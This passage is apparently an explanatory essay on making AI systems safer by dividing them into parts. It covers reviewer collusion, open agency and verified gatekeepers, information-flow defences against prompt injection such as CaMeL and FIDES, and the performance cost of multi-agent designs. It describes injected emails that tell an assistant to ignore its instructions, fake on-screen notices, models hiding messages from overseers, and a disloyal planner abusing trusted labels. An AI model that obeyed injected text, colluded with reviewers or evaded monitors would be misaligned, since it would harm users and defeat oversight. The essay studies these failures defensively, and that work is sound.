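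That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because if each question had four options, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right about 98.7% of the time. A right answer somewhere in the group is useful only if people can recognize it. Letting any critic stop a plan also blocks good plans. If three independent critics each wrongly object to 10% of good plans, at least one of them will object to 27% of those plans.

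Open agency therefore works best where objections are easy to check. If a critic objects that a floor will not bear the weight of the machines, an engineer can calculate whether it will, regardless of how reliable the critic usually is. An objection that a supplier may become too powerful in ten years is much harder to check. The managers will be tempted to judge such objections by how many critics agree, and the measurements show that this count can mislead them badly. Where available, a different type of reviewer, such as a physical simulation or a person with relevant experience, is probably more useful than another language model.

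### Could the reviewers collude?

Correlated errors are accidental, but reviewers might also knowingly approve a deceptive plan because it serves an aim they share with the planner. If capable systems reliably colluded in this way, adding reviewers would give no protection. Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can readily prevent such collusion, even if every component is superintelligent and has some incentive to deceive.

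He listed five conditions that make collusion easier: there are few actors, the scheme can succeed without all of them, they have similar histories and objectives, they make repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and they all know that these conditions hold. Collusion is disrupted when the actors are many and diverse, the scheme fails if even one of them defects, they make one-off decisions that the others mostly cannot observe, and they have little common knowledge of their circumstances.

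Developers have practical reasons to prefer conditions that disrupt collusion between AI systems. Competing planners produce better factory plans than one planner does. Critics with different expertise find more faults, and any one of them can expose a deception. If each review uses a fresh copy of a fixed model with no memory, the critic cannot reciprocate cooperation from an earlier review. A critic that checks fire exits needs the factory drawings but not the company's strategy or a list of the other critics.

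Having many critics helps a lot if they are independent. Even if each one were 90% likely to join in a deception, all twenty would join only 12% of the time. But as in the reviewer calculation, the critics may not be independent. Twenty copies of one model with the same prompt may all make the same choice, and then the chance that all twenty join is close to 90%.

Drexler considered the worst-case objection that superintelligent systems might infer from very little information that others like them exist, and might reason about decisions in a way that leads them all to cooperate without communicating. He replied that systems this capable would also infer that they were dealing with systems unlike themselves, including adversarial judges, and would conclude that collusion was risky or infeasible.

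The reply is reasonable if the other systems are different. If a developer has filled every role with the same model, an equally capable system would correctly infer that the judges are copies of itself. Drexler's argument therefore applies to well-designed groups of diverse systems, but it gives little reassurance about using one model for every role, which is the cheapest way to build an AI organization. Shared memory and long-running projects weaken the argument further because they bring back repeated decisions that other components can observe. Models may also be able to pass each other information hidden from human readers in ordinary-looking messages, which would undermine limits on what each model knows.

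None of this shows that collusion is likely. Drexler agreed with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that the case for robust collusion depended on many unstated assumptions. But developers have to create and maintain the conditions he listed, and drawing the planner and the critics as separate boxes in a diagram does not establish any of them.

### Replacing judgment with proof

Another response is to depend less on reviewers' judgment. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), a draft by the software engineer David Dalrymple (who writes as davidad), proposes requiring a mathematical proof that a plan meets stated requirements before anyone carries it out. Despite the similar name, this is quite different from Drexler's model, where critics give opinions about plans.

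The design separates three jobs. First, AI systems help people build a world model, a formal description of how the relevant parts of the world behave, and state their preferences in the same formal language. Other systems then search for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well according to the world model and those preferences. The third job is acting in real time. Dalrymple cited MuZero, a game-playing program that plans using a model it has learned, as a precedent. He thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, which suggested to him that the most effective systems are sometimes divided into parts.

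The world model does not have to be a single best guess. It can be a set of possible models, and a policy passes only if it is safe enough under all of them. If *M* is the set, π is the policy and ε is the highest acceptable risk, the requirement is roughly

P_m(harm | π) ≤ ε for every model m in M.

Suppose the company allows a 1% risk that its factory will pollute the river. The risk is 0.1%, 0.2% and 2% under three models of the groundwater. The average is below 0.8%, which is within the limit, but the plan fails because the risk under the third model is above 1%. The company then has to change the plan or find evidence that rules that model out.

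A program called a model checker tests whether the policy meets the requirement. AI systems can help it search, but the design lets them affect only how long the check takes, not whether the result is correct. The checker therefore still rejects an invalid proof even if the AI systems make correlated errors or collude to deceive it.

The weak points are the world model and the requirements. A proof that the factory will not pollute the river applies only to the river as the model describes it, so a model that leaves out an old drain will give false assurance. Dalrymple proposed that some AI services should look for events that the world model allows but people would find very surprising, and that others should look for outcomes that meet the stated requirements but people would hate. These services are reviewers too, and their blind spots matter as much as any other reviewer's. Dividing the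 work also does not remove the need to align a powerful planner. Dalrymple acknowledged this in answer to an objection from the researcher Nate Soares, though he expected the formal checks to keep the planner on its objective.

He stated his assumptions. It had to be feasible to train a world model that was accurate enough for the purpose and that people fully understood. There also had to be features of the future that people could understand and whose absence would make a catastrophe unlikely. The proofs had to become practical in time, and limits on how far ahead the system planned had to prevent it from locking in its own choices. He believed that if any of these assumptions failed, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This seems too optimistic about the world model, since people may not notice what it leaves out.

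He also had a much larger purpose than building factories, which was to create a system that could end the period of acute danger from advanced AI. Its top-level policy might run for decades and delegate short, narrow tasks to other systems. A committee of human representatives would negotiate the system's aims and decide whether to deploy it.

### From a global plan to verified software

By March 2024, Dalrymple had called the draft largely outdated and stopped using the name "Open Agency Architecture", though he still regarded its successor, Safeguarded AI, as an open agency architecture. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

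The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped a competition to fund specialized machine learning because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. He had come to think it more likely than not that the programme would choose none of the applicants. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan published in May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, reports that £18 million moved from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

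The proof checker remains after all these changes. Large numbers of AI agents would write software and proofs that it meets its specification, and a small trusted program would check the proofs. This still separates roles, but much more narrowly than either Drexler or Dalrymple first described. Ammann points out that as checking becomes automatic, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to examine these very carefully. She also lists as an open question how far the benefits depend on the AI agents being aligned and reliable.

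The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple, now an adviser to the programme, had suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration. That is a sensible place to begin because a proof about a firewall mostly requires an accurate model of a computer program, while a proof about a factory depends on modelling the river, suppliers and workers accurately.

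## What restricted interfaces between components can guarantee

People can control what enters and leaves a language model, even though nobody can fully specify what happens inside it. Drexler's principle that a system cannot reveal information it never received also applies to messages between components, no matter how intelligent the sender is or how it encodes them. If the component that books a company's flights has never received the payroll, its messages to the component that books hotels cannot contain anyone's salary, and we know this without decoding them. The hotel component also cannot get salaries from the flight component and pass them on, so the limit extends along the whole chain.

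### What a boundary can withhold

Drexler listed several such controls. Developers can choose what information goes into a component, limit its size so that it can store less, and restore it to a saved state after each job so that it keeps nothing from that job. They can also train it alongside an outside resource, such as a physics simulator. If the simulator is efficient to use, training puts little pressure on the component to develop its own, and developers can tell from its requests when it is working on physics. He thought a pattern of requests could also be a warning. A system that organizes food production needs information about cooking and delivery, but not about making neurotoxins that can be delivered in food.

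Developers can test whether an opaque message contains a certain type of information by training another network to extract it. If the network fails, the information is probably absent, unless the sender was trying to hide it, a case Drexler excluded. He did not claim that any of these controls would be sufficient.

Restricted interfaces protect particular facts, such as passwords and account balances, much better than they protect general knowledge. Withholding general knowledge from a foundation model achieves little because it learned so much in training, but its training data can't have included a password created this morning. This protection disappears if a company fine-tunes the model on its customers' emails, since the model then carries the facts in those emails into every job.

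A component can also infer information it never received. An assistant without access to medical records may still guess that its user has cancer from an appointment at a cancer clinic every Tuesday. Drexler acknowledged that inference makes the limit on what a component knows less clear. A model that has read more widely can infer more from small details, so a list of the documents it received may badly understate what it knows.

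### An email assistant in three parts

Most recent work on enforcing boundaries tries to stop prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarize her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in her mailbox to an outsider. An ordinary agent may obey, because it reads the email in the same conversation in which it decides what to do next.

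Least privilege does not prevent this attack if one agent does the whole job. The job requires reading the mailbox and sending a message, so the agent must have both permissions, and they are all the attacker needs. Dividing the job between a model that reads untrusted text but cannot act and a model that chooses actions without ever reading that text helps much more.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023, and Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) added checks on where data can go. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts. The planner is a language model that sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The reader is a language model that processes untrusted text and cannot call tools (other programs). The interpreter is ordinary code that runs the planner's program and makes the tool calls.

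For the email request, the planner's program would have three steps. It fetches the emails and stores them as "emails". It gives "emails" to the reader to summarize and stores the answer as "summary". Then it sends "summary" to the manager. The planner writes the program before the system opens any emails, and refers to their text only by name. The reader does receive the malicious email and may well try to follow its instructions, but it can only return a summary.

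Despite this division, an attacker can still change the data that the plan uses. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan in which the assistant searches a chat channel for Bob's email address and then sends him the time of a meeting. If an attacker posts a false address for Bob, the assistant follows its plan exactly and sends the meeting time to the attacker. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these records before every tool call. A rule that recipients' addresses must come from a trusted source would block the message.

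It would also block the message if the channel contained Bob's real address, because the code checks only where the address came from. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, can find such problems before the program runs. It turns the program into a map of possible steps and uses a model checker to test every path against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, the planner can use the failure to write a better plan.

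### Labels for data that nobody can trace

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, is similar, but it consults the planner after each step and shows it names in place of untrusted text. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists the people who may read it. If data comes from several sources, it is untrusted if any of them is, and its permitted readers are the people who may read all of them:

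readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The code allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. A separate rule allows actions with serious consequences only if no untrusted text influenced them.

Nobody can tell which emails influenced a particular sentence in the summary, so FIDES gives everything a model writes the combined label of everything it was shown. This rule applies Drexler's argument. Hiding a secret in a poem doesn't remove the secret's label, because the poem gets the same label. But the labels cover only what the model receives during the job. Costa and colleagues assume that the model itself is trusted and public, so any secrets it learned in training have no label.

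Sometimes the planner needs information from untrusted text, for example when a user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of her last three emails requests a meeting. FIDES can limit the reader's output to yes or no. An attacker then controls one bit of what the planner sees, which is too little to hold an instruction but enough to put a false meeting in her calendar.

### How much work gets done

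Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 goals for prompt injection attacks. All the results below used GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark misjudged, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| System | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
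|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The checks reduce successful attacks to zero. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because its planner could open the untrusted text. Separating the planner from the reader mainly recovers some of the work that the checks would otherwise block, raising the average from 42% to 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, this gain doubled to 16 percentage points.

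A better model cannot recover all of the lost work, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent.

The available comparisons for CaMeL come from the developers of rival systems, so they deserve some caution. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's checks halves the share of banking tasks it completes.

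A defence can block every attack in a test without guaranteeing that it will block others. One of AgentDojo's own defences applies least privilege by having a model judge which tools a task doesn't need and remove them. In *The Same Zero* (2026), this defence let through none of 576 attacks on the banking tasks and completed 25.0% of the work. It let through ten banking attacks when Costa and colleagues tested it with a different model and a different attack, so the zero depended on the test. The zero for FIDES follows from its rules, so it should also hold for attacks that nobody has tried, as long as the labels are right and the code checks everything.

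Checking everything is difficult. The gate tested in *The Same Zero* inspected fields with names such as "recipient", but the corresponding fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

### The exact property

These designs protect control-flow integrity and confidentiality. CaMeL provides control-flow integrity, which means that the system makes only the tool calls that a plan allows, and that the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. For confidentiality, FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which means that the system doesn't copy secret data into places where an outsider can see it. An outsider can still learn something by seeing what the system does. For example, if an assistant emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is above £10,000, the supplier learns something about the balance from getting an email, even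 if the email never mentions it.

A stricter property, noninterference, would prevent this. It requires that an outsider see the same thing in any two situations that differ only in their secrets. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that noninterference rules out many useful assistants. An assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times violates it, because the assistant is meant to tell people about her calendar.

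Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if no injection lets an attacker tell apart two secrets that he couldn't tell apart by interacting with the imaginary agent. For example, an agent can meet this definition even if an injected command makes it send its user's calendar, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. It fails if the command makes it send a password reset code, since no genuine request would produce one.

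Dongol also proved that taking permissions away is enough to secure an agent, whatever its plan, if the system permanently removes every tool an injection could use and does so before the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the secrets do not affect when the model obeys the injection. Removing the tools even a little later is not enough, because an agent that reads an email and then a secret could send the secret before it loses the ability to send messages.

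The same idea guides *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which recommends that untrusted input should never be able to trigger a consequential action, even though this makes agents less general. The assistant that has to read the mailbox and then email a summary cannot follow this rule, because it needs its sending tool after reading untrusted messages. It could instead ask the user for approval, but the approval has to be specific. If she approves sending one message without fixing its contents, an injected command can use that approval to send private data, and the system will then refuse to send the message she wanted.

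Software can also fall short of the property its designers intended. Garby and colleagues found a leak in how CaMeL tracks secrets. A program can start by marking a customer as rich, remove the mark if her balance is low, and send an email if the mark is still there. When the balance is high, the program never changes the mark, so CaMeL still treats it as public and allows the email, which reveals that her balance is high. Their own system has a machine-checked proof that every program written in its language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof does not cover what an outsider can learn from whether a program finishes.

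### When one protected agent instructs another

A property guaranteed for each agent may not hold for a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with CaMeL's separation between planner and reader. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had its own reader summarize it, and told a third agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected command to email the data to an outside address.

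The injected command never reached the planners of the first two agents. But the coordinator put the summary containing it into the sentence it sent the third agent, which treated the whole sentence as a request from its user. The third agent's planner therefore added the email to its plan. Each agent followed its own rules, but untrusted text became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to another.

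Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap between agents by giving them one channel for instructions and another for data, and by keeping the data's labels when it moves. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the two channels. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% matters because an attacker who knows about the gap would aim for it every time.

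### False content and bad aims

Control-flow integrity does not guarantee that the data is true. Costa and colleagues note that an email can make the model that reads it return an empty summary. The assistant will still send that summary to the manager. A policy could require trusted contents as well as a trusted recipient, but then the assistant could not summarize email from outsiders.

False data can also determine what the system does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner has to prepare for whatever might appear, so its plans have about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. One common branch closes cookie notices. The attackers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the reader returned its location, and the agent followed its plan by clicking the notice,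 which took it to the attackers' website. A second model that checked the reader's answers could not reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also blocking useful work. Labels help little here because "click at this point" might mean logging in or deleting a file, depending on what is on the screen.

These systems do not try to protect against a planner with bad aims. Costa and colleagues assume that the models are trustworthy, and Dongol leaves the planner's correctness out of scope. That is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider whose text never reaches the planner. But if the planner has harmful aims, the trust labels let it act on them, since its choices count as trusted whenever no untrusted text influenced them. Asked to tidy a user's files, it could delete the ones she needs most.

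The rule about permitted readers still limits a disloyal planner, because the code blocks messages to unauthorized people whatever the reason for sending them. A system that checks only for untrusted influence loses this protection. Costa and colleagues explain that such a system can assume any disclosure made in a trusted context is intentional, and a disloyal planner's disclosures would be intentional. Because the planner writes CaMeL's programs, it could also deliberately write one with the leak that Garby and colleagues found.

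*Bounded Agents* (2026) simulates a compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, rather than relying on the model to fall for an injection. This is a better test of the code around the model, but it uses only calls that the benchmark already lists as malicious. A planner with bad aims would look for harmful calls that the rules allow.

Rules can also require a person's approval. CaMeLoT, for example, can reject any plan that cuts a computer off from the network unless the security team has approved it. But the team could see what the planner proposed without learning why.

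## What decomposition costs in performance

Dividing the system accounted for part of FIDES's performance loss. Even with its security checks turned off, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an ordinary agent that reads everything in one conversation. If dividing a system usually reduces performance that much, developers who do it will lose customers to competitors who don't, and the added safety will protect very few people.

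### Ngo's dilemma

Soon after Drexler published his services model, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that the model faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

A service that could design an entire factory would need to understand engineering, law and people, so it would raise most of the same worries as a general agent. A thousand services that each calculate the width of one pipe would raise hardly any, but something would still have to make the pipes fit together, and Ngo expected that kind of job to require a broad understanding of the world too.

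Many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his essay on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind. This impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much of what he already knew, and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another that would write the essay.

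Different tasks also use the same abilities. A person uses much the same memory, language and reasoning to plan a holiday as to run a meeting. If many services need these abilities, building the abilities into one system is more efficient, especially if that system can learn new tasks as quickly as people do. Experience with foundation models largely supports this.

Ngo also doubted that people could choose good interfaces. Suppose engineers divide a system for recognizing animals into a part that finds outlines and a part that names the animal. The second part never receives information about fur, because nobody thought to send it. End-to-end training adjusts what the first part passes on to reduce errors in the final answer, and this may include patterns that no engineer could describe. In vision, language and robotics, performance had already jumped when developers replaced hand-designed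 stages with end-to-end training.

Ngo accepted that advanced AI might well have modules. He objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does, which he expected to be very uncompetitive. Drexler's safety argument depends on that requirement. Ngo pointed out that without it, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and a combination of such services could be as unsafe as any other general agent.

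Drexler's answer, in his 2019 report, was that end-to-end training needs a single objective, such as translation quality for a translation system. General capability comprises many tasks, each with its own inputs and measure of success, so it has no single objective to train for. He thought people overlooked this because the trained systems of the time were so narrow. He also expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, and believed this was due to the tasks themselves rather than human limitations.

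That reply is now much less convincing, because training on the single objective of predicting text turned out to help with many tasks at once. Developers still train models on many separate tasks afterwards, but they adjust the same weights for all of them.

Drexler also suggested that services could exchange learned vectors instead of words, and that developers could fine-tune together services that often work together. This would probably recover much of the performance that hand-designed interfaces lose. It would also make the interfaces unreadable, because each service would adapt to lists of numbers that have meaning only for the services trained with it. The services would still be separate programs, but people would find it much harder to tell what information one service had received from another.

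### One component may contain the whole problem

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares put a harsher version of the dilemma to an imaginary Drexler, while warning that he was probably misunderstanding the real one. Soares expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point suddenly extend to many new fields, but that whatever kept its aims in line with its developers' wishes will not. He argued that if developers split such a system into services, either no service has the abilities that matter and the whole collection is too weak to be relevant, or one service has them and the entire alignment problem is inside it.

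Soares added that undivided systems would improve so fast that they would end the world before people using narrow services could prevent it. If he is right, slower and weaker services are a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

In reply, Dalrymple agreed that one component of his design, the planner, would have enough general intelligence to matter, and he relied on the formal checks to keep it on its objective. He also accepted that the design avoided the central problem, if that problem was to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He called his plan a compromise and justified it by how little time there might be and how little theory existed.

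One reader replied that the central problem is less ambitious than that: to build a system that gains understanding people don't have, enough to do something impressive in the real world, without killing anyone. In this reader's view, the danger would arise earlier, when AI systems help build the world model. Dalrymple expected that stage mostly to consolidate known science, with the planner supplying the new ingenuity and the checker testing the planner's work.

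Soares's argument is weaker against open agency, Drexler's later model, because that model allows arbitrarily capable systems in every role. Soares also assumes that systems can do little useful work between being "irrelevant" and being "dangerous", which depends on abilities arriving suddenly. If abilities arrive gradually, developers can measure how much performance they lose by dividing a system as they go.

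### Why messages lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect a cost. Let C be everything a single agent has read and worked out, M a message based on C, and Y the right answer. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Because M comes only from C,

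I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

An agent that has the full context C could write the message to itself and answer from that, so an ideal agent never does worse with C than with the message alone. Drexler's limit on what a component can reveal follows from the same principle. A restricted interface that keeps payroll data from the component that books hotels will also keep out facts that would have helped it choose a hotel.

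Unlike ideal models, real ones miss facts in the middle of long documents and perform worse when given irrelevant material. A short message from another agent may therefore be more useful to them than the full text it was based on.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, combine the two effects in one formula. If an agent with context C passes on the message M, the gain from dividing the work at that point is

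G = H(C | M) − βΔ.

H(C | M) is the amount of material that the message leaves out, and Δ is how much useful information is lost with it. The weight β is larger for more capable models, because irrelevant material affects them less and a summary is therefore more likely to hurt their performance. For example, suppose one agent reads 200 pages about hotels and passes on three names and prices. That is all the next agent needs to book the cheapest hotel, but it doesn't help if the task is to find a room with step-free access.

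To test this, Yu and colleagues ran 18 comparisons on five benchmarks, including household tasks, shopping and travel planning, with models of three sizes. Their control was a single agent that followed the same list of subtasks but kept everything in one context, so the comparison measured the effect of the messages rather than of having a list. Dividing the work among agents consistently helped when the messages kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. When messages dropped useful information, the gains shrank or became losses, especially with stronger models. The formula explains this pattern better than it predicts new cases, because β stands for a model's general capability, which nobody can measure directly.

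### Extra agents and extra attempts

Many reports that teams of agents outperform single agents are misleading because the team gets more tries. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages before replying, the debate uses as many tokens as

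k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts by one agent, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 20. Anyone who compares this debate with one quick answer is comparing it with a twentieth of the work.

In an earlier study by Choi and colleagues, covering 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A majority vote among five agents before any discussion was right 74.7% of the time, but a debate among the five was right only 71.5% of the time, so the extra attempts improved accuracy and the discussion then undid part of the improvement.

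Debate between agents can lower accuracy because they persuade each other of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose each round corrects a share *a* of the wrong answers and turns a share *b* of the right ones wrong. Accuracy then moves towards *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, that level is 75%, so agents that start at 60% improve and agents that start at 85% get worse. The two shares won't stay constant in a real debate, but the calculation shows why debate can help weak models and still make strong ones less accurate.

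Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found that multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents given several attempts or a matched budget. The multi-agent system beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared once the single agent could make several attempts.

The audit includes Tran and Kiela's experiment, so the two are not independent evidence. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of tokens for reasoning about questions that require several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% accuracy, a debate 38.0% and a chain of agents 37.6%. These differences are small, but the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with it at every budget except the smallest. With only 100 tokens, several multi-agent designs did better, but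 that was too few tokens for any system to reason usefully. The budgets were also hard to enforce. Gemini models produced more visible reasoning when several calls shared a budget than when one call had all of it, which can make a multi-agent design look better than it is.

### Large gains and large losses

Question answering is a poor test of how well agents can divide practical work, which requires them to search, use tools and respond to what happens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and design on six benchmarks of practical work. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team and tried to give each the same computing budget. The table compares the single agent with the kind of team in which a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results, much as in the AI organizations that companies build.

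| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Team with coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
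| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The average change across all benchmarks and the four kinds of team was −0.3%, but results varied widely. In the finance tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of capacity to examine anything thoroughly.

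A single agent made a stone wall in PlanCraft in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and messages about the other two used up reasoning that the team needed for the task.

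The same study reports that teams whose agents worked in isolation amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause during a task, and are a poor guide to how often the final result is wrong. The isolated teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3%), but took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents.

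The coordinators caught some mistakes. Their teams left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, and contradicted themselves less often. But the most elaborate design, which combined a coordinator with direct conversations between agents, introduced new errors. In 12.4% of cases, its agents misread messages, disagreed about who was doing what, or worked from different versions of events.

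### When a single agent is already good

Kim and colleagues also fitted a rule to their results: adding agents stops helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four kinds of team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. This was not an independent test, because the rule had been fitted partly to those two benchmarks. The rule is also only a rough guide, because the relationship behind it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for there being only six benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored below the threshold, but adding a coordinator still made performance much worse.

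Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. In their team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, a second operated the database and a third gave advice on company policy. On average, the team scored 28 percentage points lower than a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

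This comparison has a serious flaw, which the paper discloses. The planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools, which only the database agent had. About three quarters of the planner's orders to change the database were not executed exactly as written. The 28-point loss therefore reflects this particular interface more than division itself. The flaw is still a good example of what worried Ngo, because people decided what each part needed to know and left out something essential.

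The policy adviser also did not appear to make the system safer, since the team did not make measurably fewer wrongful changes to the database. However, the adviser gave input only when the planner queried it, and it could not block anything. Yang and Shi designed a version with a checker that could veto orders but did not evaluate it, so their study does not show whether the benefits of a critic that can stop a transaction would outweigh its drawbacks.

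Most of the models in these comparisons were small or have since been replaced. If Kim and colleagues and Yu and colleagues are right about the effect of capability, the best current models have even less to gain from dividing up the tasks tested, though they may make teams of agents worthwhile on tasks that no single agent can yet do.

### Which tasks divide cheaply

Dividing work reduces performance little when the parts use different evidence and each part can report its result briefly. In the heat pump factory, estimating the price of steel and checking the fire exits require different documents, and both produce short answers. Arranging the machines is harder to divide because moving one machine changes where all the others can go. An agent that arranged half of them would have to pass on nearly everything it knew to the agent arranging the rest.

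Different evidence matters because, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves, when agents start with the same information, no exchange of messages can add information about the right answer, although the extra thinking may still help. But different evidence is not enough. In an experiment that gave each agent only some of the clues, debating agents did better than a group that used less computation and didn't talk, but worse than agents that received irrelevant messages and worse than random guessing among the four choices. The agents still had to recognize which of their clues mattered, pass them on and use what they received.

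In practice, a task suits decomposition if someone can write down what the next agent will need before knowing how the current step will turn out. They can do this for a list of company filings, but usually not for an unfinished argument or a half-repaired program. The next change to the program depends on why the last one failed.

### Dividing for speed and dividing for oversight

What performance figures mean for a developer depends on why it divided the system. If the aim was to finish a job sooner, or to finish more of it, the developer can compare the results with a single agent's and stop if the team isn't worth the money. A developer that divides a system so that people can check or restrict the parts expects to lose some performance, and needs to know how much the division helps people do that. Most of the comparisons above did not measure this benefit.

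*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that teams of agents are most defensible when the division matches a real difference, for example in permissions, ownership or independently verifiable expertise. The email assistant is such a case. Dividing it substantially reduced performance compared with an unprotected agent, but with the security checks on, the divided assistant completed more tasks than the undivided one.

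*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of how much oversight reduces performance. It used a language model from Anthropic and 1,200 multiple-choice questions to test a version of the factored cognition hypothesis, which Andreas Stuhlmüller proposed in 2018. The hypothesis is that hard tasks can be divided into small, mostly independent subtasks. If this is true, people may be able to check each step even when they cannot judge the final answer.

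The study compared three methods. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning and then answers. In the second method, it breaks the question into subquestions and answers them all in the same conversation. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed. In the third, factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the original question, and a final step combines the answers.

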